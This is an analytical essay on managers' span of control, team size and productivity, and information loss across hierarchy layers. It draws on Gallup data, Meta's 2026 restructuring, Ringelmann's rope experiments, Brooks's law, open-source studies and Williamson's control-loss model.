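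Most *employees* in this example are nonetheless in big teams. Of the 120 subordinates, 75 work for one of the two managers with the most people. So a typical manager can have a small team while a typical worker shares a boss with twenty or more others. The median manager's team size is therefore a poor guide to how wide spans affect workers.

The recent rise in the average comes largely from the same few managers. Harter attributes it mainly to an increase of two percentage points in the share of teams with 25 or more people. If two managers in every hundred went from 6 subordinates to 66 and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 1.2, the entire increase from 2024 to 2025.

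Managers also can't give all their time to their subordinates. Almost all (97%) do some work of their own, such as serving customers or writing code, and the median manager spends 40% of their time on it. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 24 hours for managing, which is four hours for each of 6 subordinates or two for each of 12. Both figures are too high in practice, because managers also deal with their own bosses and with other departments.

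Widening the span from 6 to 12 gives each worker two hours less of the boss's time a week, but it also halves the number of managers. Ignoring higher levels of management, a firm with 120 workers needs 20 managers at a span of 6 and 10 at a span of 12. The ten managers it no longer needs spent 240 hours a week on managing, which is 5% of the workers' 4,800 hours. (They also spent 160 hours on their own work, which someone else must now do.) If managers and workers cost the same per hour, the wider span pays unless it reduces the workers' output by more than 5%. Managers usually earn more than the people they manage, which makes the break-even loss somewhat larger.

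### Do people do worse when the boss has less time?

It is hard to tell whether wider spans cost firms more or less than that 5%, because better managers tend to get larger teams, as they did at the manufacturer that Smeets and colleagues studied. Giving them larger teams may well be good policy. According to IZA World of Labor, a wider span puts more workers under a talented manager, but each of them gets less from that manager. If two hours a week with an excellent manager are worth more than four with a mediocre one, the excellent manager should have the larger team.

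Employment offices offer a cleaner test. A caseworker divides attention among job seekers much as a manager divides it among subordinates. Germany's employment agency deliberately lowered caseloads by hiring 490 additional caseworkers in 14 of its 779 offices. Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) found in *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?* that the smaller caseloads reduced local unemployment, shortened the time people spent out of work and helped more of them find jobs. The caseworkers monitored their clients more closely and imposed more penalties, but they also put more effort into the job search and registered more vacancies.

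This result is much more encouraging than most of those for class size. One likely reason is that caseworkers rarely address many clients at once, so a smaller caseload directly increases the attention each client gets. A manager's work lies somewhere between a caseworker's and a teacher's. The German result therefore makes it likely that very wide spans do some harm, but a firm can't use it to choose between a span of 8 and one of 15. Some of the clients who found jobs may also have displaced job seekers elsewhere, an effect with no obvious equivalent inside a firm.

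Gallup has far more data on managers. Its analysis of 92,252 teams in 104 organizations looked at engagement, meaning how involved people feel in their work. Among teams of up to 19 people, the more engaged ones were more productive and lost fewer members. Among larger teams, the more engaged ones were also more productive in services, transportation and healthcare, but the link varied widely in other industries. Because the analysis compares more and less engaged teams of similar size, it does not show whether a team of 25 would do better as three teams of eight.

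Harter concludes that the number of direct reports matters less than regular feedback or the manager's talent. In seven Gallup studies with 44,025 responses, about 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, compared with about 25% of the rest. Team size made little difference to either figure.

This is weak evidence that wide spans are harmless. People who already like their jobs may be more inclined to call a conversation meaningful. More importantly, if large teams do harm, it is probably because they leave the manager too little time for such conversations, so comparing only people who received feedback would miss that harm. Gallup also sells tools for selecting and training managers, so it has an interest in concluding that talent and training matter most.

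The Gallup figures are more convincing about managers who have too much work of their own. Managers who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work are less engaged, and the gap grows with team size. Those who spend less than 40% stay more engaged than average at any team size. The time left for managing seems to matter, as one would expect if attention is the scarce resource.

### What makes a wide span workable

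Graicunas's calculation would be better if it counted hours. Suppose a manager has 24 hours a week for managing. Each subordinate needs some individual time, and each pair of subordinates whose jobs interlock needs 15 minutes of the manager's time to keep their work consistent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an office and a factory can have very different limits.

| Individual time per subordinate each week | Largest span if all jobs are separate | Largest span if every pair interlocks |
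|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 12 |

If the jobs are separate, cutting the time a manager spends on each person to a quarter quadruples the span. If the jobs interlock, the same cut adds only four people, because coordination takes up most of the manager's week. Real teams fall between these two cases, and a good manager tries to move towards separate jobs by dividing the work so that fewer people depend on each other.

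This fits most of what the older writers noticed. Hamilton allowed larger groups where each member had less responsibility. Routine work needs little individual time and often little coordination, so one supervisor can handle dozens of people on a production line. Skilled staff also need less individual time, and IZA World of Labor lists their knowledge, along with better communications technology, among the reasons spans have widened. But skilled people often do work that must fit together, such as designing parts of one product, so greater skill may widen the span less than a firm hopes.

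Harter recommends a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee every week, which sets a rough minimum for individual time. With 12 subordinates, these conversations take three to six hours, which fits easily into the 24 hours a week available for managing. With 50, they take 12.5 to 25 hours, so 30-minute conversations alone would take slightly more time than the manager has for managing. Large teams also seem harder to manage from a distance. Larger teams are associated with lower engagement among managers who work from home some or all of the time, but team size makes little difference to managers who are on site.

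### The flattening of firms in 2025 and 2026

Large employers have recently been removing managers, and technology companies have gone furthest. According to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they reason that a firm may need fewer people to schedule meetings, summarize performance reviews and track deadlines if AI can do these tasks, and that decisions may travel faster through fewer layers. Lichtenberg presents AI as both a cause of wider spans and a justification for them.

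AI can be only part of the cause. In Gallup's figures, the average span was already 10.9 in 2024, so roughly two thirds of the increase since 2013 had happened by then. Chief executives' spans had been widening long before that. How much time the new tools save is also unclear. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 75% of human-resources leaders thought managers were already overwhelmed. The survey measured opinions rather than managers' work, but its result would be surprising if software had saved managers hours.

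Meta, the owner of Facebook, had been turning managers back into ordinary staff since 2023, and in March 2026 it created an Applied AI unit with one manager for every 50 people, according to LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026). Many management experts had considered about 25 the limit. "It's going to end in tragedy," André Spicer, the dean of a London business school, told Fortune (2026). By the arithmetic above, a manager who also does the usual amount of other work can give each of 50 subordinates at most 29 minutes a week.

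Meta began to retreat within three months. In June its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, promised to limit managers to about 20 direct reports, IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'* reports. That would raise each person's share of a manager's time to 72 minutes. Later that month chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told staff that Meta would scale back its expansion of managers' responsibilities, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026).

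Fifty people per manager was probably too many, but Meta changed so much at once that its experience is weak evidence about the span. It had just laid off about 8,000 people, disproportionately managers, and moved thousands of others into the new unit, many with little say. It had also started recording keystrokes on employees' laptops to train AI agents. People in the unit had reasons to be unhappy regardless of how many people each manager supervised, and Meta has published no figures on whether they got less done.

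The plan also relied on AI improving quickly. At a staff meeting in July, Zuckerberg said that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) had advanced more slowly over the previous four months than the company expected. He added that its bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet" (Reuters, quoted in Marneedi, 2026, *Zuckerberg 'Admits' Meta's Layoffs Were Ineffective*). More capable agents might still make such wide spans workable, though someone would have to supervise the agents too.

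In September Meta started asking some staff in Applied AI whether they would like to become managers again, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). The moves are voluntary, and it is not clear whether every team in the unit is now below the promised limit. Meta had moved roughly 7,000 people into the unit. They would need 140 first-line managers at a span of 50 and 350 at a span of 20, so keeping Bosworth's promise would mean finding about 210 more.

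## Why do larger teams produce less per person?

People in large groups each get less done even on tasks that need almost no management. The classic example is pulling on a rope. A shortage of managers' attention therefore can't be the only reason.

### Ringelmann's rope

In the 1880s Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard men could pull alone and in groups. He found that the average pull per person fell as groups grew, which psychologists call the *Ringelmann effect*. The table uses the figures in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, by Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979).

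| Men pulling | Total pull | Pull per man | Share of solo pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 kg | 63 kg | 100% |
| 2 | about 117 kg | 59 kg | 93% |
| 3 | 160 kg | 53 kg | 85% |
| 8 | 248 kg | 31 kg | 49% |

Eight men pulled harder than three, but the five extra men added only 88 kg between them, less than two of them could have pulled separately.

For decades psychologists knew these results only from a short German summary of 1927, and Latané and colleagues thought Ringelmann was a German psychologist who had never published. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original 1913 article, in which comparing groups with individuals was a side issue. Ringelmann blamed the loss on poor coordination, though he knew motivation might matter too.

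The psychologist Ivan Steiner later introduced the term *process loss* for the gap between what a group could produce, given its members' abilities, and what it does produce. Eight men who can each pull 63 kg alone could pull 504 kg together, but they pull only 248 kg, so their process loss is 256 kg. Some of this loss may come from poor coordination, as when people pull at different moments, and some from reduced motivation.

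Steiner also noticed that Ringelmann's losses are proportional to the number of pairs in the group. Two men form one pair and lose about 9 kg of pull, three men form three pairs and lose 29 kg, and eight men form 28 pairs and lose 256 kg, so the loss is about 9 kg per pair. The pattern cannot continue for long, because at that rate a ninth man would reduce the total and fifteen men would exert no pull at all. It is therefore weaker evidence for coordination as the cause than it first seems.

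*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) repeated Ringelmann's measurements with 102 students and better equipment, including footrests and a rope held at constant tension. Pairs pulled at 91% of their members' combined solo strength, groups of three at 82%, and groups of six at 78%. The losses after the third person were too small to distinguish from chance. The effect seems to be real, but slipping feet and bad timing may have caused some of the steep decline in Ringelmann's larger groups.

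### Imaginary teammates

Ingham and colleagues then ran a second experiment that ruled out poor coordination as a cause. Each of 36 students pulled alone and blindfolded, but in some trials he believed that up to five others were pulling behind him. The others were the experimenters' helpers, who swayed the rope slightly and made sounds of exertion. Any drop in force therefore had to come from the student's own weaker effort.

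Latané and colleagues ran a similar experiment with shouting. Six students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of a crowd, so the experimenters could make one of them believe he was shouting with others when he was alone. The table shows performance per person as a percentage of solo performance.

| Group size | Rope, real group | Rope, imagined group | Shouting, real group | Shouting, imagined group |
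|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 82% | 85% | not tested | not tested |
| 6 | 78% | 86% | 36% | 74% |

In the rope experiment, reduced effort seems to explain nearly all of the loss in groups of two and three, and about two thirds of it in groups of six. In the shouting experiment, Latané and colleagues attributed about half of the loss to poor coordination and half to reduced effort, which they named *social loafing*. Their design also fixed a weakness in the rope experiment, where the students who weren't pulling watched those who were. A student pulling alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder because of it.

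Most of the coordination loss in shouting occurs because sound waves from different people are not in step, so the sound pressure from n equally loud people grows only with √n. Two people who both shout as loudly as they can therefore reach 71% of their combined solo pressure, and six reach 41%. In an earlier experiment without imagined groups, Latané and colleagues measured 71% and 40%. These are almost exactly the values expected if nobody loafed, so the good evidence for loafing comes only from the imagined groups.

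One reason people loaf is that nobody can tell who did what. If ten people share a reward equally, someone whose extra hour of work is worth $50 to the group gets only $5 of it. Economists call this an *agency problem*, a conflict between what a worker wants and what the person they work for wants. Latané and colleagues expected loafing to disappear if each member's contribution could be identified and rewarded.

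### Brooks's law, step by step

Rope-pulling experiments can show the productivity lost when people work in a group but not the benefits of group work, since nobody can specialize in one part of a pull. People can specialize when they build software. Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, combines several causes of delay that change in quite different ways as a team grows.

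A team has to train each newcomer only once, but the training takes up colleagues' time. Suppose a new programmer takes 20 working days to learn the project and needs all of a colleague's time during that period. By the end, the team is 20 days of work behind, and it catches up only on day 40. Hiring this person delays a project due in 30 days but speeds up one due in a year.

Some work also can't be divided, because each step needs the result of the one before. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Finally, people whose work depends on each other's have to keep each other informed, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

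A hypothetical job shows how indivisible work and communication affect a team differently. The job takes one person 100 days, including 20 days of work that can't be shared. In the last column, each team member also spends 2% of the shared phase communicating with each colleague.

| Team size | Days needed if communication is free | Days needed if it takes 2% per colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
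| 5 | 36 | 37 |
| 10 | 28 | 30 |
| 25 | 23 | 26 |
| 40 | 22 | 29 |
| 50 | 22 | 100 |

Indivisible work only makes additional people nearly useless, but communication can make them slow the job down. The job goes fastest with about 25 people, and 50 people take as long as one. This happens only if everyone has to keep up with everyone else, which a sensible manager would try to avoid. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes Brooks's own remedy, a "surgical team" in which a few specialists make most of the changes to the code and everybody else supports them.

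### An experiment with up to 32 people

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) tested larger teams on more realistic work. The researchers randomly assigned paid online workers to 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. Each team had an hour to go through 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage. The researchers then compared each map with a checked list of 49 events and took off points for missing events and false ones.

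Average scores rose with team size, although many workers in the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and that a smaller team would have done better. Each additional person seemed to add less than the one before, but this could be due to chance. Even a real decline would be weak evidence about teamwork, because there were only 49 events to find, which limited how much larger teams could improve.

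Workers in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, judging by the number and kind of actions they took. They also chose easier work, spending about half as much time classifying events and more time dismissing irrelevant tweets, which takes one click. They did this even though the researchers monitored each worker's activity and paid for it, which suggests that identifying contributions does not fully prevent loafing. However, pay depended on active time and the team's result, so someone who spent the hour dismissing tweets earned as much as a teammate doing the harder work.

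To test whether teamwork made up for the lost effort, Mao and colleagues combined the maps of people who had worked alone into artificial teams. Small artificial teams scored higher than real teams of the same size, but with 16 or more people the real teams did better, averaging 0.535 out of 1 against 0.348. Only eight real teams were that large, and the experiment did not test adding people late, so it says little about the training part of Brooks's law. Still, it is good evidence against the belief that members of a 30-person team must hinder one another.

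### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, provide much more data because they record who changed what and when. Two research teams with members at ETH Zurich used these records and reached opposite conclusions.

In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) counted the changes developers made in each five-day period across 164 projects. On average, output grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many changes. Two years later, Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 larger projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. According to figures in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), each doubling of team size was associated with about 15% fewer changes and 22% less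 edited text per active developer.

Maillart and Sornette replied that the two teams had studied different kinds of projects. Most projects in the 2014 study had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues had chosen projects with more than 50. The 2014 study had itself found that the advantage of size faded once more than 30 to 50 developers were active.

This explanation is reasonable, but it is a small part of the answer. Gut and Goldman applied each team's method to the other team's projects and counted the projects in which output grew faster than team size.

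| | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The method mattered far more than the projects, and Gut and Goldman found a bias in each study's method. Sornette and colleagues had apparently averaged only the highly statistically significant results, which removed many periods when team size made little difference. Scholtes and colleagues had included each project's first days online, when one or two people often upload code that took months to write, which makes tiny teams look extremely productive. Correcting both biases and using all the projects cut the disagreement from 99 percentage points to 49.

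Much of the rest probably comes from how each study defined a team. Sornette and colleagues counted everyone who made a change in the same five days. Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone who had made one in the past 295 days, so someone who corrected a single typo stayed on the team for most of a year. Both results could easily be true, because more developers turn up before a release and each does more, while over the years a popular project collects many people who do very little.

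Neither result shows what would happen if a manager added a developer. A busy week can both bring in more developers and raise output. Sornette and colleagues also point out that a few people do most of the work in these projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. That would raise average output even if the developers never helped each other.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022) covers 201 projects chosen to span the whole range of sizes, from 2 developers to 1,711. It excludes unusually large changes, which should remove many of the uploads. Doubling team size was associated with a 13% to 21% fall in output per member, depending on the measure, and a 22% to 30% fall between teams with similar patterns of collaboration. The study probably gives the best estimate for open-source software. Even so, the first range implies that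 a doubled team produces roughly 60% to 75% more in total. Team size alone explained at most 11% of the variation in productivity, so other factors matter more.

Even these figures depend on the software that extracts the data. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated each of three software development studies with four extraction tools, and the choice of tool changed the conclusion of one study. For commercial software, Gut and Goldman cite an analysis of industry data that found neither economies nor diseconomies of scale in most cases.

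### Dunbar's number

If communication limits teams, there might be a largest group in which people can still know one another. In the early 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that this limit is about 150 people. Primates with a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. Dunbar fitted a line to the data for monkeys and apes and extended it to the human neocortex to estimate human group size. *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (Lera and Sornette, 2019) gives the usual range as 100 to 250.

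That range is much too narrow for such an extrapolation. Lindenfors and colleagues (2021) repeated the calculation with newer data and with methods that account for similarities between related species. One method gave a 95% interval of 2 to 336 people and another gave 4 to 520, so they concluded that the human limit cannot be inferred from primate brains. Dunbar replied that their statistical methods were unsuitable, and that real human communities and personal networks cluster around 150 anyway. The evidence from human groups is the better argument, but if it is right, the primate data are unnecessary, and it shows a typical size rather than a maximum.

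In any case, Dunbar's number concerns stable personal relationships, and most colleagues in a large firm don't need one. Lera and Sornette show how such a limit could arise in a group where everyone deals with everyone. They model the output of N people as

μN^β − λN²,

where μ measures how productive cooperation is and λ how costly communication is. If β is 1.5, output peaks at 150 people when μ is about 16 times λ. They chose that ratio to produce 150, so the model doesn't confirm the number. But it does show how easily such a limit could move. If communication cost half as much, the best size would be four times as large, or 600.

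Splitting an organization into groups helps even more. If 1,000 people form groups of about a dozen, and only one person from each group deals with the other groups, the communication needed in this model falls to about a fiftieth. A limit on how many people anyone can know therefore restricts the size of an organization's groups much more than its total size.

### When more people help

Adding people works best when they can do their parts separately, as in sorting tweets. But even perfectly divisible work can occupy only as many people as there are pieces. One of the 32-person teams in the typhoon experiment sorted all 1,567 tweets before the hour was up, and more sorters would then have had nothing to do.

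People also help a team by knowing different things. If each of five members independently has a 30% chance of knowing how to fix a fault, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them knows (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five learned the same things from the same course, the chance stays at 30%. So a team gains little from a new member who knows much the same things as the existing ones, though that person adds just as much coordination work.

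The large teams in Mao and colleagues' experiment would probably have done worse if their members had not checked each other's work. The same number of people working alone found more of the real events between them, because a large set of independent reports is likely to include a correct one. But the set also included many wrong reports that nobody had removed, and beyond about eight people, adding another person's separate map made the combined map worse. Team members could see and correct each other's reports. An editor might have achieved the same by cleaning up the separate maps afterwards, but the experiment did not test that.

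## What is lost as orders and reports pass through layers of management?

Dividing an organization into groups keeps the number of links manageable, but orders and reports must then travel between the groups and the top, and they can change on the way. The economist Kenneth Boulding thought this distortion might be the most fundamental reason why organizations eventually stop benefiting from growth. He argued in 1966 that the larger and more authoritarian an organization is, the more likely its leaders are to operate in "purely imaginary worlds". Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned this remark into a model of how large a firm should grow.

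### From owl to cat

Williamson's evidence came from psychology experiments that Frederic Bartlett ran in the 1920s and 1930s on *serial reproduction*, in which each person passes on what they received from the one before, as in the game of telephone. When eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl this way, the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Names and numbers in texts rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites, yet the participants often believed they had passed on everything important.

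Newer experiments agree that handing information over does damage. In *Bartlett revisited* (2014), one person who recalled a list of words again and again remembered about as many each time, but the number fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, studied 116 short stories that each went through three people. At every step, 55% to 60% of the words and concepts were new. One story was about a lonely man who bores the neighbors with politics while his wife is away caring for a grandchild. By the third retelling, the wife was avoiding him because the two of them fought over politics. (An old version of ChatGPT shortened the stories at first but changed little after that.)

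These experiments exaggerate how much is lost in firms. The storytellers worked from memory and in their own words, while an employee can reread an email or ask the boss what it meant. People also retell familiar kinds of stories more accurately, and take more care with a strict audience. Ost and Costall's *Misremembering Bartlett* points out that Bartlett never held that remembering is always inaccurate.

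One study suggests that the loss depends on what managers pass down. *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of controlling people. Control by output, or judging people by results, passed through three levels with little loss. Control by behavior, or watching how people work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions. So a sales target may pass through a hierarchy with less loss than a style of management. But the study didn't measure what share of the chief executive's wishes employees carried out, which is the number needed for Williamson's model.

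### Williamson's model

Suppose a boss carries out 90% of what the chief executive wants, and a worker carries out 95% of what the boss wants. The worker then carries out 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of what the chief executive wants. Williamson assumed that this fraction, a, is the same at every level, and that nothing lost at one level is recovered at another. With n levels, including the chief executive and the workers, an order is passed down n − 1 times, so the workers carry out a^(n−1) of what the chief executive wants.

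Williamson thought that a is below 1 because messages get garbled, as in Bartlett's chains, and because executives have limited attention. When a firm expands, its busy chief executive can learn about the new parts only by knowing less about the old ones, and so gives each part less detailed orders. The loss can occur without anyone being lazy or disobedient, though conflicting goals would make it worse.

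The model has six other quantities:

- s is the span of control, so the firm has s^(n−1) production workers.
- P is the price of a unit of output.
- r is the cost of materials and other non-wage inputs per unit.
- w₀ is a production worker's wage.
- b is the ratio between the wages of one level and the level below, and is greater than 1.
- Output is (as)^(n−1), which means that each worker would produce one unit if nothing were lost.

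Net revenue is then

(P − r)(as)^(n−1) − w₀sⁿ/(s − b).

The second term approximates the wage bill for all levels. The exact sum is w₀(sⁿ − bⁿ)/(s − b), but bⁿ is tiny next to sⁿ when spans are wide. Dividing both terms by the number of workers shows that each worker brings in (P − r)a^(n−1) and costs w₀s/(s − b), which includes a share of the managers' pay. Adding a level multiplies the number of workers by s but reduces what each one brings in.

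In this example, the span is 10, wages rise by half at each level (b = 1.5), and a worker's wage is half of what a fully controlled worker would bring in, so w₀/(P − r) = 0.5. With managers' pay included, each worker costs 0.588(P − r). The table shows the results for a = 0.90, with money in units of P − r.

| Levels | Workers | Brought in per worker | Left per worker after wages | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
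| 3 | 100 | 0.810 | 0.222 | 22 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.729 | 0.141 | 141 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.656 | 0.068 | 679 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.590 | 0.002 | 225 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 0.531 | −0.057 | −56,794 |

The firm does best with five levels and 10,000 workers. To get a general formula, Williamson treated n as a continuous number and looked for the point where another sliver of a level adds as much to costs as to revenue. Setting the derivative of net revenue to zero gives

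(P − r)(as)^(n−1) ln(as) = w₀sⁿ ln(s)/(s − b).

Dividing both sides by (P − r)s^(n−1) leaves

a^(n−1) = [w₀/(P − r)] × [s/(s − b)] × [ln s/ln(as)],

and taking logarithms gives the best number of levels:

n* = 1 + (1/ln a) × [ln(w₀/(P − r)) + ln(s/(s − b)) + ln(ln s/ln(as))].

In the example, the right-hand side of the middle equation is 0.5 × 1.176 × 1.048 = 0.616. The firm should therefore grow until about 62% of the chief executive's intentions survive, which happens at 5.59 levels, or about 39,000 workers.

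### A limit that could be anywhere

If a rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the best size rises from 39,000 workers to about 8 billion, or roughly everybody alive. (In whole levels, it goes from 10,000 to 10 billion.)

| Fraction carried out at each level (a) | Best number of levels | Production workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.8 | 650 |
| 0.90 | 5.6 | 39,000 |
| 0.92 | 6.9 | 830,000 |
| 0.95 | 10.9 | 8 billion |
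| 0.99 | 53.4 | about 10⁵² |

The last firm would have more workers than the Earth has atoms. The best size is so sensitive to a because the firm stops growing at about the same total loss whether a is 0.90 or 0.95. Raising a from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the loss at each level, so the firm can have about twice as many levels before it reaches that total, and doubling the number of levels roughly squares the number of workers.

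The other inputs matter almost as much. With a at 0.90, lowering the wage from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the best size from 39,000 workers to 5.1 million. Keeping the wage at 0.5 and narrowing the span from 10 to 5 cuts the best size to about 61. Narrower spans should raise a, since each manager has more time per subordinate, but a would have to reach about 0.954 to bring the firm back to 39,000.

Given its assumptions, the model shows that a limit exists, but it gives almost no indication of where, because nobody can measure *a* to within a few percentage points. Its more detailed predictions are also doubtful. A later version, in which wider spans lower *a*, predicts that larger firms have more levels and narrower spans. Mookherjee suspects that this prediction depends on the formula Williamson chose, and the payroll data described earlier show wider spans in larger companies.

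### Can anyone repair a message on the way?

In 1980 Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller proposed a model in which organizations can grow forever without losing efficiency, because managers who monitor effectively reduce errors as messages travel instead of only adding to them. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model because it would make a copy of a message more faithful than the original.

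A manager who compares several damaged copies of an order can produce a version more accurate than any of them, though never more accurate than the original. Suppose a yes-or-no order reaches a manager by three independent routes, each wrong 10% of the time. If the manager follows the majority, the order is wrong only 2.8% of the time. In the model of *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), where signals weaken as they pass through layers, each extra round of majority voting also delays the onset of loss.

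Voting can correct mistakes in a summary, but someone must send and compare the extra messages. It also doesn't address Williamson's other reason for control loss, which is that summaries leave out details the chief executive has no time to read.

### Supervisors who watch supervisors

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) modeled a firm whose owner can't watch everybody and hires supervisors, who may slack off too. They found that shirking need not limit the firm's size at all, which is surprising because the loss seems like it should build up with each layer.

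They started from the model described earlier, in which an owner has limited time to check on workers. Anyone caught slacking gets paid only for the time they worked, and everyone else gets full pay.

An invented example shows how the firm grows. An owner watches ten people closely enough that each works 80% of the week. A full week's work brings in 1 unit and average pay is 0.5, so the owner earns 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3. The owner then makes the ten supervisors. They still work only 80% of the week, so each gets eight subordinates instead of ten. Each of the 80 new workers gets as much attention as the original ten did, and so also works 80% of the week. They bring in 64 and pay for all 90 employees is 45, so the owner earns 19. Another layer adds 640 workers and raises profit to 147, and the owner can keep adding layers this way indefinitely.

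Slacking doesn't accumulate from layer to layer, because a supervisor affects output only by checking on people. A firm can make up for lazy supervisors by giving each one fewer people to check, which means paying a few more salaries. In Williamson's model, by contrast, whatever a manager loses is missing from the work of everyone below them.

The result depends on employees not knowing when they will be checked. If they know exactly when someone is watching, they work only then. Every hour of work would require an hour of supervision, which would itself require an hour of supervision, and so on up to the owner. Because the owner has a fixed number of hours in a week, the firm would have a maximum size. Random checks remove this limit because one hour of checking can motivate many hours of work.

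Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss the result because it depends on "brave additional assumptions", and they cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. But Mookherjee describes later versions in which the owner can't observe the supervisors' effort directly, and the firm can still grow without limit under plausible conditions. A better objection is that supervisors and workers can collude. A worker who had an easy week may pay the supervisor to keep quiet about it. In one example Mookherjee mentions, collusion limits the firm's size because a larger hierarchy is less likely to expose inconsistent reports. In another, supervisors with overlapping duties check each other and the limit disappears. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, find a limit without collusion. Employees in their model profit from information only they have, and the resulting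 inefficiency depends on the length of the hierarchy.

So agency problems can limit a firm's size, but adding layers doesn't automatically make them worse. Calvo and Wellisz leave garbled messages out of their model, so their result doesn't refute Williamson's.

### Spending more on accuracy at the top

*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combined the two models. Managers both supervise and contribute to production, so a worker's output depends on the effort of every manager above. The firm chooses how many layers to have, how many people each manager supervises, and the pay and effort at each level.

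Economists disagree about whether these losses limit a firm's size. Mookherjee concludes that they do if perfect effort is impossibly expensive, because the losses then accumulate as the firm grows. But Goubko and Mishin (2008) report in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* that profit in Qian's model keeps rising with size. Their result fits better with Qian's finding that top managers work harder and earn more as the hierarchy expands. Top managers are few, and each affects a large part of the firm, so it is profitable to spend heavily on getting their work right.

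Suppose the lowest managers lose 10% of what passes through them, and the loss halves with each layer above, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. Then at least 81% of the chief executive's intentions survive, however many layers there are. The firm can afford this even if halving a manager's errors doubles the manager's salary. If each manager supervises 10 people, each layer has a tenth as many managers as the one below, so its salaries total a fifth as much. At the prices in Williamson's example, such a firm would never have a reason to stop growing.

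Williamson's limit therefore depends on every layer losing the same fraction. Real firms seem to put more effort into coordination near the top. Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, argues that this is efficient for much the same reason, and cites a 1965 study in which the share of managers whose main job was planning or coordination rose with rank. But if some loss is unavoidable however much managers are paid, there is still a limit, although the 0.99 row in the table shows how distant it could be. Goubko and Mishin's model allows either outcome, and they could not tell from reasonable parameter values which one applies to actual firms.

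### Sudden collapse

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think Williamson was too optimistic because his model leaves out time. A boss who knows less about the firm asks worse questions, gets less useful answers, and then knows even less. They simulated one boss and one subordinate for 100 rounds of decisions. The boss was extremely intelligent, the subordinate was honest and obedient, and the only problem was a little random noise in every message. In eight of ten runs, control lasted for a while, then collapsed suddenly and permanently. The other two also collapsed when run for longer. They conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a completely stable environment.

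The evidence for this is weak. In the first version of the simulation, the quality of the subordinate's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions, and control did not collapse. The paper describes that assumption as unrealistic, citing experiments in which people distort material more when it makes less sense to them. Control collapsed only in a later version, which raised the quality of the question to the power 1.2. The experiments may justify some such change, but they don't supply the number 1.2, and the paper acknowledges that the model proves nothing. A real boss who suspects something is wrong can also visit the factory or talk to customers, which interrupts the spiral. The simulation adds a fixed amount of extra information in each round, but the simulated boss never looks for more when things go badly.

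### Why have layers at all?

Layers of management lose information, but economists have proposed several benefits that could explain why firms have them. The most basic is speed. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity and asks how many an organization needs to reach a decision within a given time.

If reading and adding one sales figure takes a minute, one clerk needs 1,000 minutes to add up 1,000 figures. Ten clerks can each add up 100 figures and then combine their subtotals in pairs, which takes four more rounds, for a total of 104 minutes. A hundred clerks need 17 minutes and 500 need 11. Beyond that, more clerks don't help, because the clerks still have to combine their subtotals in rounds. With unlimited staff, doubling the number of figures adds only about one minute.

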